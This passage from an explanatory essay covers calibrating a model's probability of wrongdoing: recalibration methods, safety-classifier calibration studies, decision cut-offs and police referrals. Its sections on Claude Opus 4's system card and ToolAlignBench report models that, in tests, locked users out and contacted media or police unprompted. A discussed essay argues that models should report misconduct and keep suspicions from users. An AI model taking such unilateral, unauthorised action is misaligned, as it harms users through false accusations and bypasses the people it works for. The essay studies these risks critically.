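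Suppose the model in the example moves to a setting where one case in ten is wrongful. The prior odds fall from 1 to 1/9, so the corrected probabilities of 0.85, 0.20 and 0.10 become 0.39, 0.027 and 0.012. These are the shares of wrongful cases the three groups would have in the new setting. Applying the same adjustment to the model's original probabilities gives 0.68, 0.31 and 0.14, which are much too high. The adjustment assumes that the probabilities were right at the old base rate, so a tester should recalibrate first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) reports that temperature scaling is unsuitable for this recalibration and that adding an offset for each class works better.

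Knowing the base rate can help even without labelled cases. A tester who knew only that half the cases in the example were wrongful could adjust the model's probabilities by changing its implicit prior from 0.825 (its average stated probability) to 0.5. The probabilities would become 0.80, 0.46 and 0.24, and the Brier score would fall to 0.149.

If the new base rate is unknown, expectation–maximisation can estimate it from unlabelled cases. It adjusts the probabilities to a guessed base rate, takes their average as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. Iqbal and colleagues tried this on Jev, starting from its implicit prior. On hate speech, where Jev's calibration error was 27.9% before any shift, the procedure lowered the error under simulated shifts by only 1.8 percentage points. Recalibration with labelled cases lowered it far more. This is to be expected, because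 the procedure changes its estimate only if the average prediction differs from the starting prior. On the 200 cases, it would start at 0.825, find an average of 0.825 and stop, leaving the model's probabilities as high as before.

### What no correction can add

All these corrections use only the model's stated probability. In the example, the 15 benign cases at 0.95 have the same stated probability as the 85 wrongful ones, so any correction must give all 100 the same new probability. No remapping of the three values can therefore achieve a Brier score below 0.12625 on these cases. A lower score would require more information about each case or a better model.

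*Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) shows that isotonic regression recovers each case's true probability if the model's ranking is already the best possible. If the ranking is worse than that, the corrected probabilities may be calibrated, but they will still be averages over cases that a better ranking could separate.

Temperature scaling leaves the AUC unchanged, and so does Platt scaling if *b* is positive. Isotonic regression can change it slightly by creating ties. In the four equal groups that illustrated CORP, with shares of 10%, 30%, 20% and 85%, merging the middle two raises the AUC from 0.791 to 0.804 because their shares were in reverse order. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that, in general, the new ROC curve is the convex hull of the old one.

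The gain may not carry over to new cases. If the dip from 30% to 20% arose by chance in the sample and the true shares were 10%, 20%, 30% and 85%, the merger would lower the AUC from 0.818 to 0.804. Anyone who also needs a ranking can sort by the original numbers and use the corrected ones as probabilities.

### Evidence from safety classifiers

Safety classifiers, also called guard models, provide the broadest evidence on how much such corrections help in practice. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on 12 datasets of requests to AI models and the models' replies. Each classifier's confidence comes from the token probabilities of its two labels, "safe" and "unsafe".

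Calibration was poor throughout. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% on requests (WildGuard) and 11.4% on replies (MD-Judge). Several classifiers, including Llama-Guard and WildGuard, gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%. These figures concern confidence in the verdict, so they don't show whether a classifier overstated or understated the chance of harm. Llama-Guard probably understated it on one collection of requests, where it missed 60.9% of the unsafe requests and flagged only 2.4% of the safe ones.

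The study can't show how well the classifiers ranked texts because it reports F1 scores, which depend on a single cut-off. Two of its seven collections of requests also contain no safe requests to rank the unsafe ones against. WildGuard's results on requests designed to evade safeguards, an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%, are therefore not a clear case of good discrimination with bad calibration.

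Temperature scaling helped only modestly. For Llama-Guard, the average ECE on replies from ten different AI models fell from 31.7% to 29.0%. MD-Judge's ECE on the standard collections of replies rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. One reason is that Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on a single collection of 450 requests and then used it everywhere. When they instead fitted it on 100 labelled cases from the same source as the test, results were better for the three classifiers they tested.

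| ECE on WildGuardMix requests | Uncorrected | Temperature from another collection | Temperature from 100 matching cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama-Guard2 | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama-Guard3 | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |

Liu and colleagues also tested contextual calibration, an offset that needs no labels. The method runs the classifier on a blank text and corrects for any lean toward "safe" or "unsafe" as bias. Llama-Guard gave a single space a 75.5% probability of being "safe", so the method multiplies its odds of "unsafe" by about 3, and its average ECE on requests fell from 28.5% to 25.8%. WildGuard gave the space a 99.5% probability of being "safe", so the method multiplies its odds of "unsafe" by about 200, and its average ECE rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. A high probability of "safe" is weak evidence of bias here because a blank text is safe.

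Temperature scaling worked much better in Hu's Safety-Flag comparison than it did for Liu and colleagues. Fitting one temperature per model on half of the pooled items reduced calibration error on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Both halves came from the same seven benchmarks, which probably explains much of the difference.

This correction also applies to confidence in the verdict, and it can leave the probabilities of harm wrong in the same direction for both verdicts. OLMo-2-7B's error rates imply that about 82% of the items it flagged were harmful, as were 37% of those it cleared. Overall, 68% of its verdicts were right. If a temperature brought its confidence to 0.68 for both kinds of verdict, its average confidence would match its accuracy. But the probability of harm would then be 0.68 for flagged items and 0.32 for cleared ones, which is too low in both groups, and only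 an offset can raise both.

### Newer classifiers

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 classifiers, most of them newer, on seven datasets. Average ECE ranged from 8.75% to 25.77%. Unlike Liu and colleagues, Lek, Mălan and colleagues also measure ranking, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which equals the base rate for a random ranking and 100% for a perfect one.

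| Classifier | Precision-recall area | ECE | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7% | 8.75% | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3% | 9.51% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7% | 10.91% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 84.1% | 12.74% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1% | 13.84% | 0.113 | 0.48 |

Qwen3Guard ranked texts best but was the worst calibrated of these five, while Llama Guard 3 ranked them clearly less well but had the second-lowest ECE of all 13. Llama Guard 4 scored worse than Llama Guard 3 on every measure. Always answering 0.5 would give a logarithmic score of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.25. Llama Guard 4's logarithmic score is worse than that, although its Brier score is far better. A few very confident mistakes can cause this, and temperature scaling would probably reduce their effect.

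LLaDA-Guard, Lek and colleagues' own system, estimates a likelihood ratio instead of asking a model for a verdict. It hides parts of the text and measures how well the model can fill them in when told that the text is safe, and again when told that it is unsafe. The difference between the two log-likelihoods estimates the log of the ratio. The system turns this into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, so a user who knew the real base rate could add its log-odds as an offset.

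The best average ECE is lower than in 2024, but differences between the datasets account for some of the apparent progress. Llama Guard 3 had an average ECE of 16.1% on requests and 24.0% on replies in Liu and colleagues' tests, but 9.51% here. The comparison also uses the classifiers' uncorrected probabilities. A team with a few hundred labelled cases might do better to recalibrate Qwen3Guard than to choose the classifier with the lowest ECE. A single recalibration curve wouldn't work for every dataset, however, since Qwen3Guard's ECE ranged from 3.2% on one collection of replies to 26.9% on one collection of requests.

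### Predicting whether a reply will turn unsafe

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) estimates a different probability, the chance that a reply the model has only begun will end up unsafe. The researchers stop the model after its first few tokens, let it finish the reply 16 times, and have a second model judge each version. The share judged unsafe is the training target, so 4 unsafe replies out of 16 give a target of 0.25. ProbGuard learns to predict this share from the probabilities the model gave to candidate tokens at each step so far.

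Unlike with ordinary conduct, a tester can estimate the true probability for a single model reply, because a computer can restart the same reply as often as needed. After ten tokens from Qwen3-8B on one set of prompts, ProbGuard had a Brier score of 0.014 and an ECE of 0.025, compared with 0.115 and 0.098 for the best rival.

These Brier scores measure error against the share of continuations that are unsafe, so they aren't comparable with the others in this section. When half of the continuations are unsafe, a prediction of 0.5 scores zero, but it would score 0.25 against ordinary labels. Most of the rival systems also had a different task, such as judging whether a finished text is unsafe, so the large gap mainly shows the value of training on the quantity one wants to predict.

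ProbGuard's probabilities also depend on the judge. Of the replies that a dataset's annotators had labeled safe, ProbGuard's judge labeled 5.8% unsafe and GPT-5 labeled 41.4% unsafe. A probability calibrated to ProbGuard's judge would be much too low for someone who accepted GPT-5's standard.

### How unsafe content differs from wrongful conduct

"Unsafe" in these datasets is only a rough stand-in for "wrongful". The labels cover fraud, privacy violations and violence, but also profanity, sexual content and self-harm. Somebody who asks a chatbot about suicide may need help and has done nothing wrong, yet a safety classifier should flag the message. Conversely, a forged invoice can consist entirely of harmless words and still be wrongful because of facts outside the text, such as that nobody delivered the goods.

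Many of the datasets also label requests rather than conduct. Asking how to launder money is different from laundering it, and a novelist might ask for research. The closest match is the moral-judgement portion of Safety-Flag, whose 200 items each describe an action that annotators labelled as moral or immoral. These descriptions are short, though, and contain little of the conflicting evidence found in a company's files.

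The safety studies suggest that, in judgements of wrongdoing, uncorrected confidence is likely to be too high, the error will vary between collections, and labels from the intended setting will help more than labels from elsewhere. The studies' particular error rates and temperatures shouldn't be carried over to these judgements.

### Fitting and checking a correction

A tester must check the correction on cases that were not used to fit it. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that isotonic regression always has zero calibration error on the data it was fitted to, so a perfect result there is not evidence that the correction will work on new cases. If the true shares in the example are 85%, 20% and 10%, a map fitted to 200 cases will have an average Brier score of about 0.128 on new ones, only slightly worse than 0.12625 because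 the map has just three steps. If labels are scarce, the tester can divide the cases into five parts, fit on four, check on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for checking. Both cases in a matched pair should stay in the same part, as should payments approved by the same manager.

The precision of the correction usually depends more on the number of wrongful cases than on the total. When benign cases are plentiful, the standard error of the offset, in log-odds, is at least about 1 over the square root of the number of wrongful cases. With 10 wrongful cases, a corrected probability of 10% is compatible with true values from about 6% to 17%. With 100, the range narrows to about 8% to 12%. Isotonic regression needs more cases because it estimates each step separately. The 20% in the example comes from 10 wrongful cases out of 50, so the true share could plausibly be between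 11% and 33%.

If one case in 1,000 is wrongful, finding 100 wrongful cases by random sampling means labelling about 100,000. The tester can label fewer cases by sampling those with high stated probabilities at a higher rate, then weighting each labelled case by the inverse of its chance of selection. The tester should still label some cases with low probabilities, because otherwise the correction can't account for wrongdoing that the model missed.

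A temperature fitted to very few cases can make calibration worse. Mattei and Loureiro show that if a model makes no mistakes on the fitting cases, the best-fitting temperature pushes every probability to 0 or 1. A model that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of making no mistakes in 20 cases. Mattei and Loureiro suggest capping *b* at 1, so that the correction can never raise confidence. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) fitted temperatures to 20 labelled exam questions at a time, and the average calibration error for PaLM2-Large rose from 0.063 to 0.079.

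A team can also use its labels to train a small classifier. On hate speech, one that Iqbal and colleagues trained became more accurate than Jev with only 100 to 250 labelled examples. A team with several hundred labels should compare a corrected general model with a classifier trained on the same labels, which might also rank cases better.

Each kind of conduct needs its own calibration check. Li and colleagues found that the language model LLaMA-65B was better calibrated over 57 exam subjects combined than on most of the subjects separately, because overconfidence in some cancelled underconfidence in others. For PaLM2-Large, a correction based on the average over all subjects raised the calibration error from 0.063 to 0.082. They trained a second model to choose a correction after reading 20 unlabelled questions, which lowered the error to 0.053. This could help with kinds of conduct that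 have few labels, but the method needs many other kinds with plenty of labels to learn from. A simpler compromise is to fit one *b* for all conduct and a separate offset for each kind with enough wrongful cases.

A correction applies only to the model, prompt and setting it was made for, because changing any of them can change how often conduct given a probability of 0.8 is actually wrongful. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Llama-Guard's ECE was 10.5% on replies written by Llama2 and 49.4% on replies written by another model, Solar. The two groups contained only 69 and 45 replies, so the figures are rough, but the difference is large enough to matter.

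Settings also change over time. Khaleghpour and McKinney fitted Platt and isotonic corrections to a period of cryptocurrency transactions in which 8.6% were illicit, and tested them on a later period in which 4.6% were. The corrected probabilities still matched the outcomes better than the original ones. But the AUC fell from 0.977 to 0.853 between the two periods, which a change in base rate alone would not cause. Adjusting the odds for the new base rate would therefore not have been enough, and no recalibration could have restored the model's earlier ability to rank illicit transactions above legal ones.

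A team can watch for such changes by labelling a small random sample at regular intervals and fitting Platt scaling to the already corrected probabilities. If the correction still holds, *a* will be close to 0 and *b* close to 1. Mattei and Loureiro trace a version of this test to the statistician David Cox in 1958. A change in *a* alone suggests a new base rate or a stricter labeller, and a new offset may be enough. If *b* or the AUC has also changed, the team should refit the whole correction and find out why the model now separates the cases differently.

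## Deciding when a probability justifies action

The right cut-off for acting on a probability, even a well-calibrated one, depends on how harmful it would be to act against an innocent person and to leave a real wrong alone. A payment with a 40% chance of being fraudulent may justify a review, but it hardly justifies calling the police.

Let C_false be the cost of acting in a benign case and C_miss the cost of not acting in a wrongful one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of wrongdoing is *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false and not acting has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

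(1 − *p*) × C_false < *p* × C_miss,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a false accusation and a miss are equally bad, the probability cut-off for acting is 0.5. If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a miss, the cut-off is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9.

Legal standards of proof imply cost ratios of this kind. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) cites a survey in which US federal judges put "preponderance of the evidence" at about 55% on average and "clear and convincing evidence" at about 75%. Under the cost rule, a 55% threshold implies that a false finding is about 1.2 times as bad as a missed one, and a 75% threshold implies that it is three times as bad.

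The rule works only if *p* is calibrated. Suppose a company applies the 0.9 cut-off to the 200-case example using the model's stated probabilities. It reports the 100 cases at 0.95, of which 15 are benign, for a loss of 15 × 9 = 135 units. It also misses the 15 wrongful cases at lower values, which adds 15 units and brings the total to 150. The correct probability for the top group is 0.85, which is below the cut-off, so a company using corrected probabilities would report nobody, as if it had ignored the model. It would miss all 100 wrongful cases, for a loss of 100 units, which is 50 less than the loss from trusting the stated probabilities.

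Miscalibration leads to a worse decision only when the cut-off falls between the stated probability and the correct one. If a false accusation were five times as harmful as a miss, the cut-off would be 0.83. Both 0.95 and 0.85 exceed it, while 0.80, 0.60 and their corrected values fall below it. The company would report the same 100 cases with or without the correction, and the total harm would be 90.

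### Uses that need a ranking and uses that need the number

Some uses rank cases by probability and need no cut-off. A company might send the 20 most suspicious cases each month to a human reviewer. In the example, all 20 would come from the 100 cases tied at 0.95, and on average 17 would be wrongful, compared with 10 if the company chose at random. Recalibrating the model would change neither figure.

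But a ranking doesn't show whether 20 is a sensible number. The company would review 20 cases even in a month with no wrongdoing. If only one case in 100 were wrongful, the same procedure would find about one wrongful case a month instead of 17. To decide whether to hire a second reviewer or stop after ten cases, the company needs to estimate how many wrongful cases are left to find.

Decisions to decline a task, warn somebody or report somebody all depend on the probability itself, and each needs its own cut-off. The table uses invented penalties for the 200 cases.

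| Act | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of a miss | Cut-off | Total cost, stated probabilities | Total cost, corrected probabilities | Total cost of never acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | 1 | 5 | 0.17 | 100 | 80 | 500 |
| Warning | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Reporting | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 150 | 100 | 100 |

The cut-off for declining is low because an honest user who is refused can usually get help elsewhere. Given the harm from each kind of mistake, a model should decline cases with a corrected probability of 0.20, even though four in five are benign, but it should not warn or report anyone in that group.

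The cut-off applies to each case, not to the flagged cases as a whole. If the company warned everyone with a stated probability of 0.80 or above, 63% of its warnings would be right, which is above a cut-off of 0.5. But most warnings in the group at exactly 0.80 would be wrong, and not warning that group would reduce the total loss from 60 to 30.

### What rarity demands

The rarer wrongdoing is, the stronger the evidence must be to reach any of these cut-offs. Pollanen derives the required strength from the odds form of Bayes' theorem. Let *r* be the base rate and *t* the share of flags that should be correct. A flag is right often enough only if

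likelihood ratio ≥ [*t* / (1 − *t*)] × [(1 − *r*) / *r*].

The table gives the required ratio at four base rates.

| Base rate | Ratio needed to be right half the time | Ratio needed to be right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 81 |
| 3% | 32 | 291 |
| 1% | 99 | 891 |
| 1 in 6,500 (European card fraud) | about 6,500 | about 58,500 |

At a 3% base rate, a flag must be about 32 times as likely in a wrongful case as in a benign one to be right half the time. The flag at 0.95 in the 200-case example is 5.67 times as likely, so it would be right about 15% of the time.

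Pollanen examines the tools that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent offence if released before trial. In most jurisdictions, between 2% and 5% of released defendants are arrested for such an offence, and the tools have likelihood ratios of roughly 2 to 6 in the published evidence. In data on 4,743 defendants in Broward County, Florida, the "high risk" flag of COMPAS, a widely studied tool, had a ratio of 4.3. Of the defendants it flagged, 47% reoffended under a broad definition of violent reoffending that had a base rate of 17.3%. At a base rate of 3%, about 12% of those flagged would reoffend. Pollanen adds that recalibration can't help because it leaves these ratios unchanged.

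One objection is that these base rates come only from released defendants, and judges may have detained the most dangerous people. Pollanen replies that doubling the base rate to 6% would still leave the required ratio at about 16.

A stricter cut-off can raise the ratio, so the bound is less firm than the title suggests, but the number of cases missed depends on discrimination. If the scores follow the two bell curves of equal width used in signal detection theory, a tool with an AUC of 0.70 could reach a ratio of 32 only at a cut-off that caught about one violent defendant in 50,000. A tool with an AUC of 0.93 could reach the same ratio while catching about 45% of violent defendants. Better ranking would therefore help far more than any adjustment to the probabilities.

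Uneven record-keeping can lower the ratio for some people more than others. In Pollanen's hypothetical example, two groups have the same 3% base rate, and a tool counts ten recorded risk factors. Each factor appears in the records of 15% of the harmless people in one group and 35% of those in the other, because the police watch the second group more closely. The tool flags 62.4% of the dangerous people in both groups, but 64% of the people it flags in the first group are dangerous, compared with 11% in the second. A company that kept fuller records on its junior staff than on its directors could expect a similar pattern.

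Requiring many warning signs at once does not necessarily help either. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) imagines a system that checks each person for 1,000 signs, each of which occurs by chance in 0.5% of innocent people, and flags anyone with at least 15. An innocent person has five signs on average and about a 0.02% chance of being flagged. That is far higher than the chance of having 15 signs named in advance, about 1 in 30 decillion, because any 15 signs trigger a flag. In a city of a million innocent people, the system would flag about 226. If the city also contained 20 wrongdoers and the system caught them all, only 8% of the people it flagged would be guilty. A model that reads thousands of files and adds up small oddities runs the same risk.

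### Measuring a rare base rate

The base rate is hard to measure when violations are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Each day the company draws a random sample, weighted towards content that many people saw or that looks risky, and has a language model label it. The company corrects the estimate for the weighting, but the model's labelling mistakes still distort it, just as noisy labels distort an observed share of wrongful cases.

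If 0.1% of views go to violations, and the labeller finds 90% of those views and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, the measured share is about 0.19%, nearly double the true share. The missed violations lower the estimate by 0.01 percentage points, while the false alarms raise it by about 0.1. Dobi and colleagues therefore write their prompts to minimise false alarms, subject to a minimum hit rate, and treat any sudden rise in the measured share as suspect until they have checked it.

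The correction for noisy labels works here too, but it requires a very accurate estimate of the labeller's false-alarm rate. A labeller that raises no false alarms on 3,000 benign test cases could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A company that adjusted its model's probabilities using the uncorrected rate of 0.19% would nearly double the odds of wrongdoing assigned to every case.

The correction also fixes only the total. About half of the flagged items in the example would still be innocent, and nobody could tell which ones without reviewing them again. Pinterest can tolerate these errors because it is estimating a share, and most of its false positives turn out to be borderline material. They would be harder to accept at a company that reported every flagged item, because it would report the innocent ones too.

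### Models that report people in tests

In May 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a system card, a report on safety tests, for its model Claude Opus 4. According to VentureBeat, the card described scenarios in which the model could run commands on a computer, had instructions such as "take initiative", and found serious wrongdoing by its users. In these scenarios, the model frequently locked users out of systems or sent evidence to the media and the police. Anthropic wrote that such intervention was "perhaps appropriate in principle" but had "a risk of misfiring" if the model saw incomplete or misleading information, and it advised users to be careful with instructions like "take initiative".

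An automated check of 414 test conversations found 58 in which Claude Opus 4 took surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly asked for, compared with 36 to 45 for three other Claude models. These counts include actions other than reporting and don't separate justified actions from mistaken ones, so they can't be used to calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. They also depend on the choice of scenarios, which Anthropic called "largely-arbitrary".

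After a public backlash, the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman said that the behaviour appeared only in tests with "unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions". One critic jokingly asked why anybody would use such a tool when language models commonly mistake recipes for spicy mayonnaise for something dangerous. Such false alarms matter most in ordinary use, where nearly all the material a model reads is innocent. Fortune (2025) praised Anthropic's openness and asked whether the backlash would discourage other companies from publishing similar tests.

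In ToolAlignBench, models contacted outsiders about 4.6 times as often in scenarios with evidence of wrongdoing as in the matched safe ones. If 3% of real situations involved wrongdoing and the models behaved as they did in the test, only about one contact in eight would be justified. The true share of justified contacts could be higher than this rough estimate, because real innocent situations are probably less suspicious on average than safe scenarios designed as close matches.

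*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that developers should give the AI systems working inside their companies proper channels for reporting misconduct, and train the systems to use them. It concedes that models already report people when they shouldn't, but says nobody has yet optimised them to report well, for instance by making reports "calibrated to the evidence". Its main remedy is for the model to investigate before reporting. In one example, a model notices that somebody has changed a safety test to skip three cases. It looks up who approved the change, finds a record of the faults in the old cases, confirms that better ones have replaced them, and files no report.

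The odds formula shows how strong the evidence from such an investigation has to be. In the 200-case example, the top group has corrected odds of 85 to 15, or 5.67, and reporting requires odds of 9. One further independent finding that is 1.6 times as common in wrongful cases as in benign ones would be enough. At a 3% base rate, the same group has odds of only 0.175, so the further evidence would need a combined ratio of about 51. A forged signature might be strong enough, but another odd date probably wouldn't be.

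The proposal seems plausible for misconduct that leaves checkable records, but the essay reports no experiment that tests it. The essay warns that models may have less context and worse calibration than employees, and that their false reports could make the real ones harder to find. Somebody could also plant evidence to get a colleague reported. The essay therefore recommends acting on such reports as little as possible until evaluations have measured their reliability, and it leaves open whether a reasonable ground truth for appropriate reporting can be defined.

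A well-calibrated model could still make unwanted reports. In a 2026 post, Anthropic distinguishes models that fail to notice a harm from models that recognise a problem and act on it through an unauthorised channel, and argues that the two need different safeguards. A model of the second kind may estimate the probability of wrongdoing very well but respond to it in the wrong way, so a tester should measure the probability and the action separately.

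### Referrals to the police

Companies already report some users to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the procedure for ChatGPT conversations about violence. Automated systems flag a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and a smaller number get a deeper investigation. The company notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others.

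OpenAI changed its threshold for referring accounts to the police after an attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. It had banned the attacker's account in June 2025, before the attack, but had not told the police. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that reviewers had found no credible and imminent planning that met the threshold. The company has since made its criteria more flexible, so that a user need not have discussed a target, means and timing to be referred. It would now refer the same account.

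In terms of the cost rule, OpenAI lowered its cut-off, as a company should if it had underestimated the harm of a miss. But the attack alone isn't evidence enough that the old cut-off was wrong, because any cut-off above zero will miss some attackers. Looser criteria also lead to more referrals of harmless people. Those mistakes get far less attention than missed attacks, so a company that adjusts its criteria only after public failures will tend to lower the cut-off too far.

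On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 police referrals between July and September. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI did not say in its post how many referrals led to arrests or charges, which countries received them, how many users or conversations they came from, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

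OpenAI's total of 200 referrals in a quarter is compatible with almost any level of accuracy. O'Leary puts the number of users in the hundreds of millions. Among 200 million harmless users, a false-alarm rate of one in a million per quarter would produce 200 mistaken referrals, which would account for the whole total. For half of the referrals to be right, the rate would have to be about one in two million. Several rounds of human review might achieve that, but confirming it would require data on outcomes.

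An outsider judging calibration would need the probability that reviewers gave each case before the referral and what investigators later found. Nobody can check the category "imminent and credible" against a frequency until OpenAI states what probability it stands for. If the company meant at least 80%, and investigators confirmed 140 of 200 referrals, the confirmed share would be 70%, with a 95% interval of about 64% to 76%. One quarter's referrals would therefore be enough to expose a large error.

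The finding would have to concern the user's plans rather than whether violence followed, because a referral that prevented violence would otherwise count as a false alarm. Outcomes for referrals also do not show how many cases were missed. To estimate that number and measure discrimination, OpenAI would have to follow up a random sample of conversations that its staff reviewed but did not refer, and some that its systems never flagged.

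OpenAI does publish counts for some other reports. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation between January and June 2026. Accuracy cannot be judged from that count without data on outcomes. The company has promised a regular safety report on violence, starting in early 2027, but Rijo points out that it has not said which metrics the report will contain.

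### Whether a probability should decide at all

A critic might say that some acts should not depend on a probability, however well calibrated it is. Suppose 95 of the 100 payments that an office made last week were fraudulent, each payment has a different signatory, and nothing in the files distinguishes one payment from another. Assigning each payment a 0.95 probability of fraud is then perfectly calibrated. If a false accusation is nine times as harmful as a miss, minimizing expected harm means accusing all 100 signatories, because five false accusations do 45 units of harm and 95 misses do 95. Many people would still think it wrong to punish any one of them on this evidence, because it contains nothing about what that person did. Philosophers of law call such cases proof paradoxes, and Pollanen cites legal scholars who doubt that statistics about a group can justify punishing an individual.

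The critic objects that the accused is entitled to see the evidence and reply to it, whatever the probability. Raising C_false, the weight given to an unfair accusation, doesn't fully answer this objection, even if it brings the cut-off close to 1. A reply can also change the probability. According to Rijo, one of OpenAI's referrals concerned a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's answers. If so, investigators judged him without seeing answers that might change how his messages should be understood.

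It is better to use the probability to decide whether to ask a question or pass the case to a person, and to leave the accusation to a procedure in which both sides can speak. This also makes the cut-off much less sensitive to errors in the probabilities. Suppose a review adds a loss of 0.15 units and always finds the truth. A review then has a lower expected loss than doing nothing whenever the probability exceeds 0.15, and accusing somebody without a review has a lower expected loss than reviewing only above about 0.98. With the corrected probabilities in the 200-case example, a company would review the 150 cases in the top two groups, for a total loss of 27.5 units including the five missed cases. With the uncorrected probabilities it would review all 200, for a loss of 30. Miscalibration now adds 2.5 units of loss, compared with 50 when the company had to choose between reporting and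 doing nothing.

The advantage of using corrected probabilities shrinks if reviewers make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse 5% of innocent people and clear 10% of wrongdoers, the cut-off for a review rises to 0.44. With the corrected probabilities, the company then reviews only the top group, and the total cost is about 45, compared with 85 with the uncorrected ones. Reviewers who defer to the model would make more such mistakes, so a company should test how often they clear innocent people whom the model has flagged with high confidence.

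Escalation can also do serious harm before any hearing. The Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. To the person concerned, a police referral is closer to an accusation than to a question, so it needs a higher probability than milder steps do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account if this happens repeatedly. OpenAI also lets users appeal enforcement decisions, but users can't appeal a referral they don't know about.

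Asking the suspect first is not always possible. *AIs as Whistleblowers* advises a model not to mention its suspicions to a user who may be the wrongdoer, since a guilty user could destroy the evidence. The model should instead record its findings where only reviewers and monitors can see them. This delays the user's right to reply but preserves it, provided the reviewers hear from the user before imposing any penalty.
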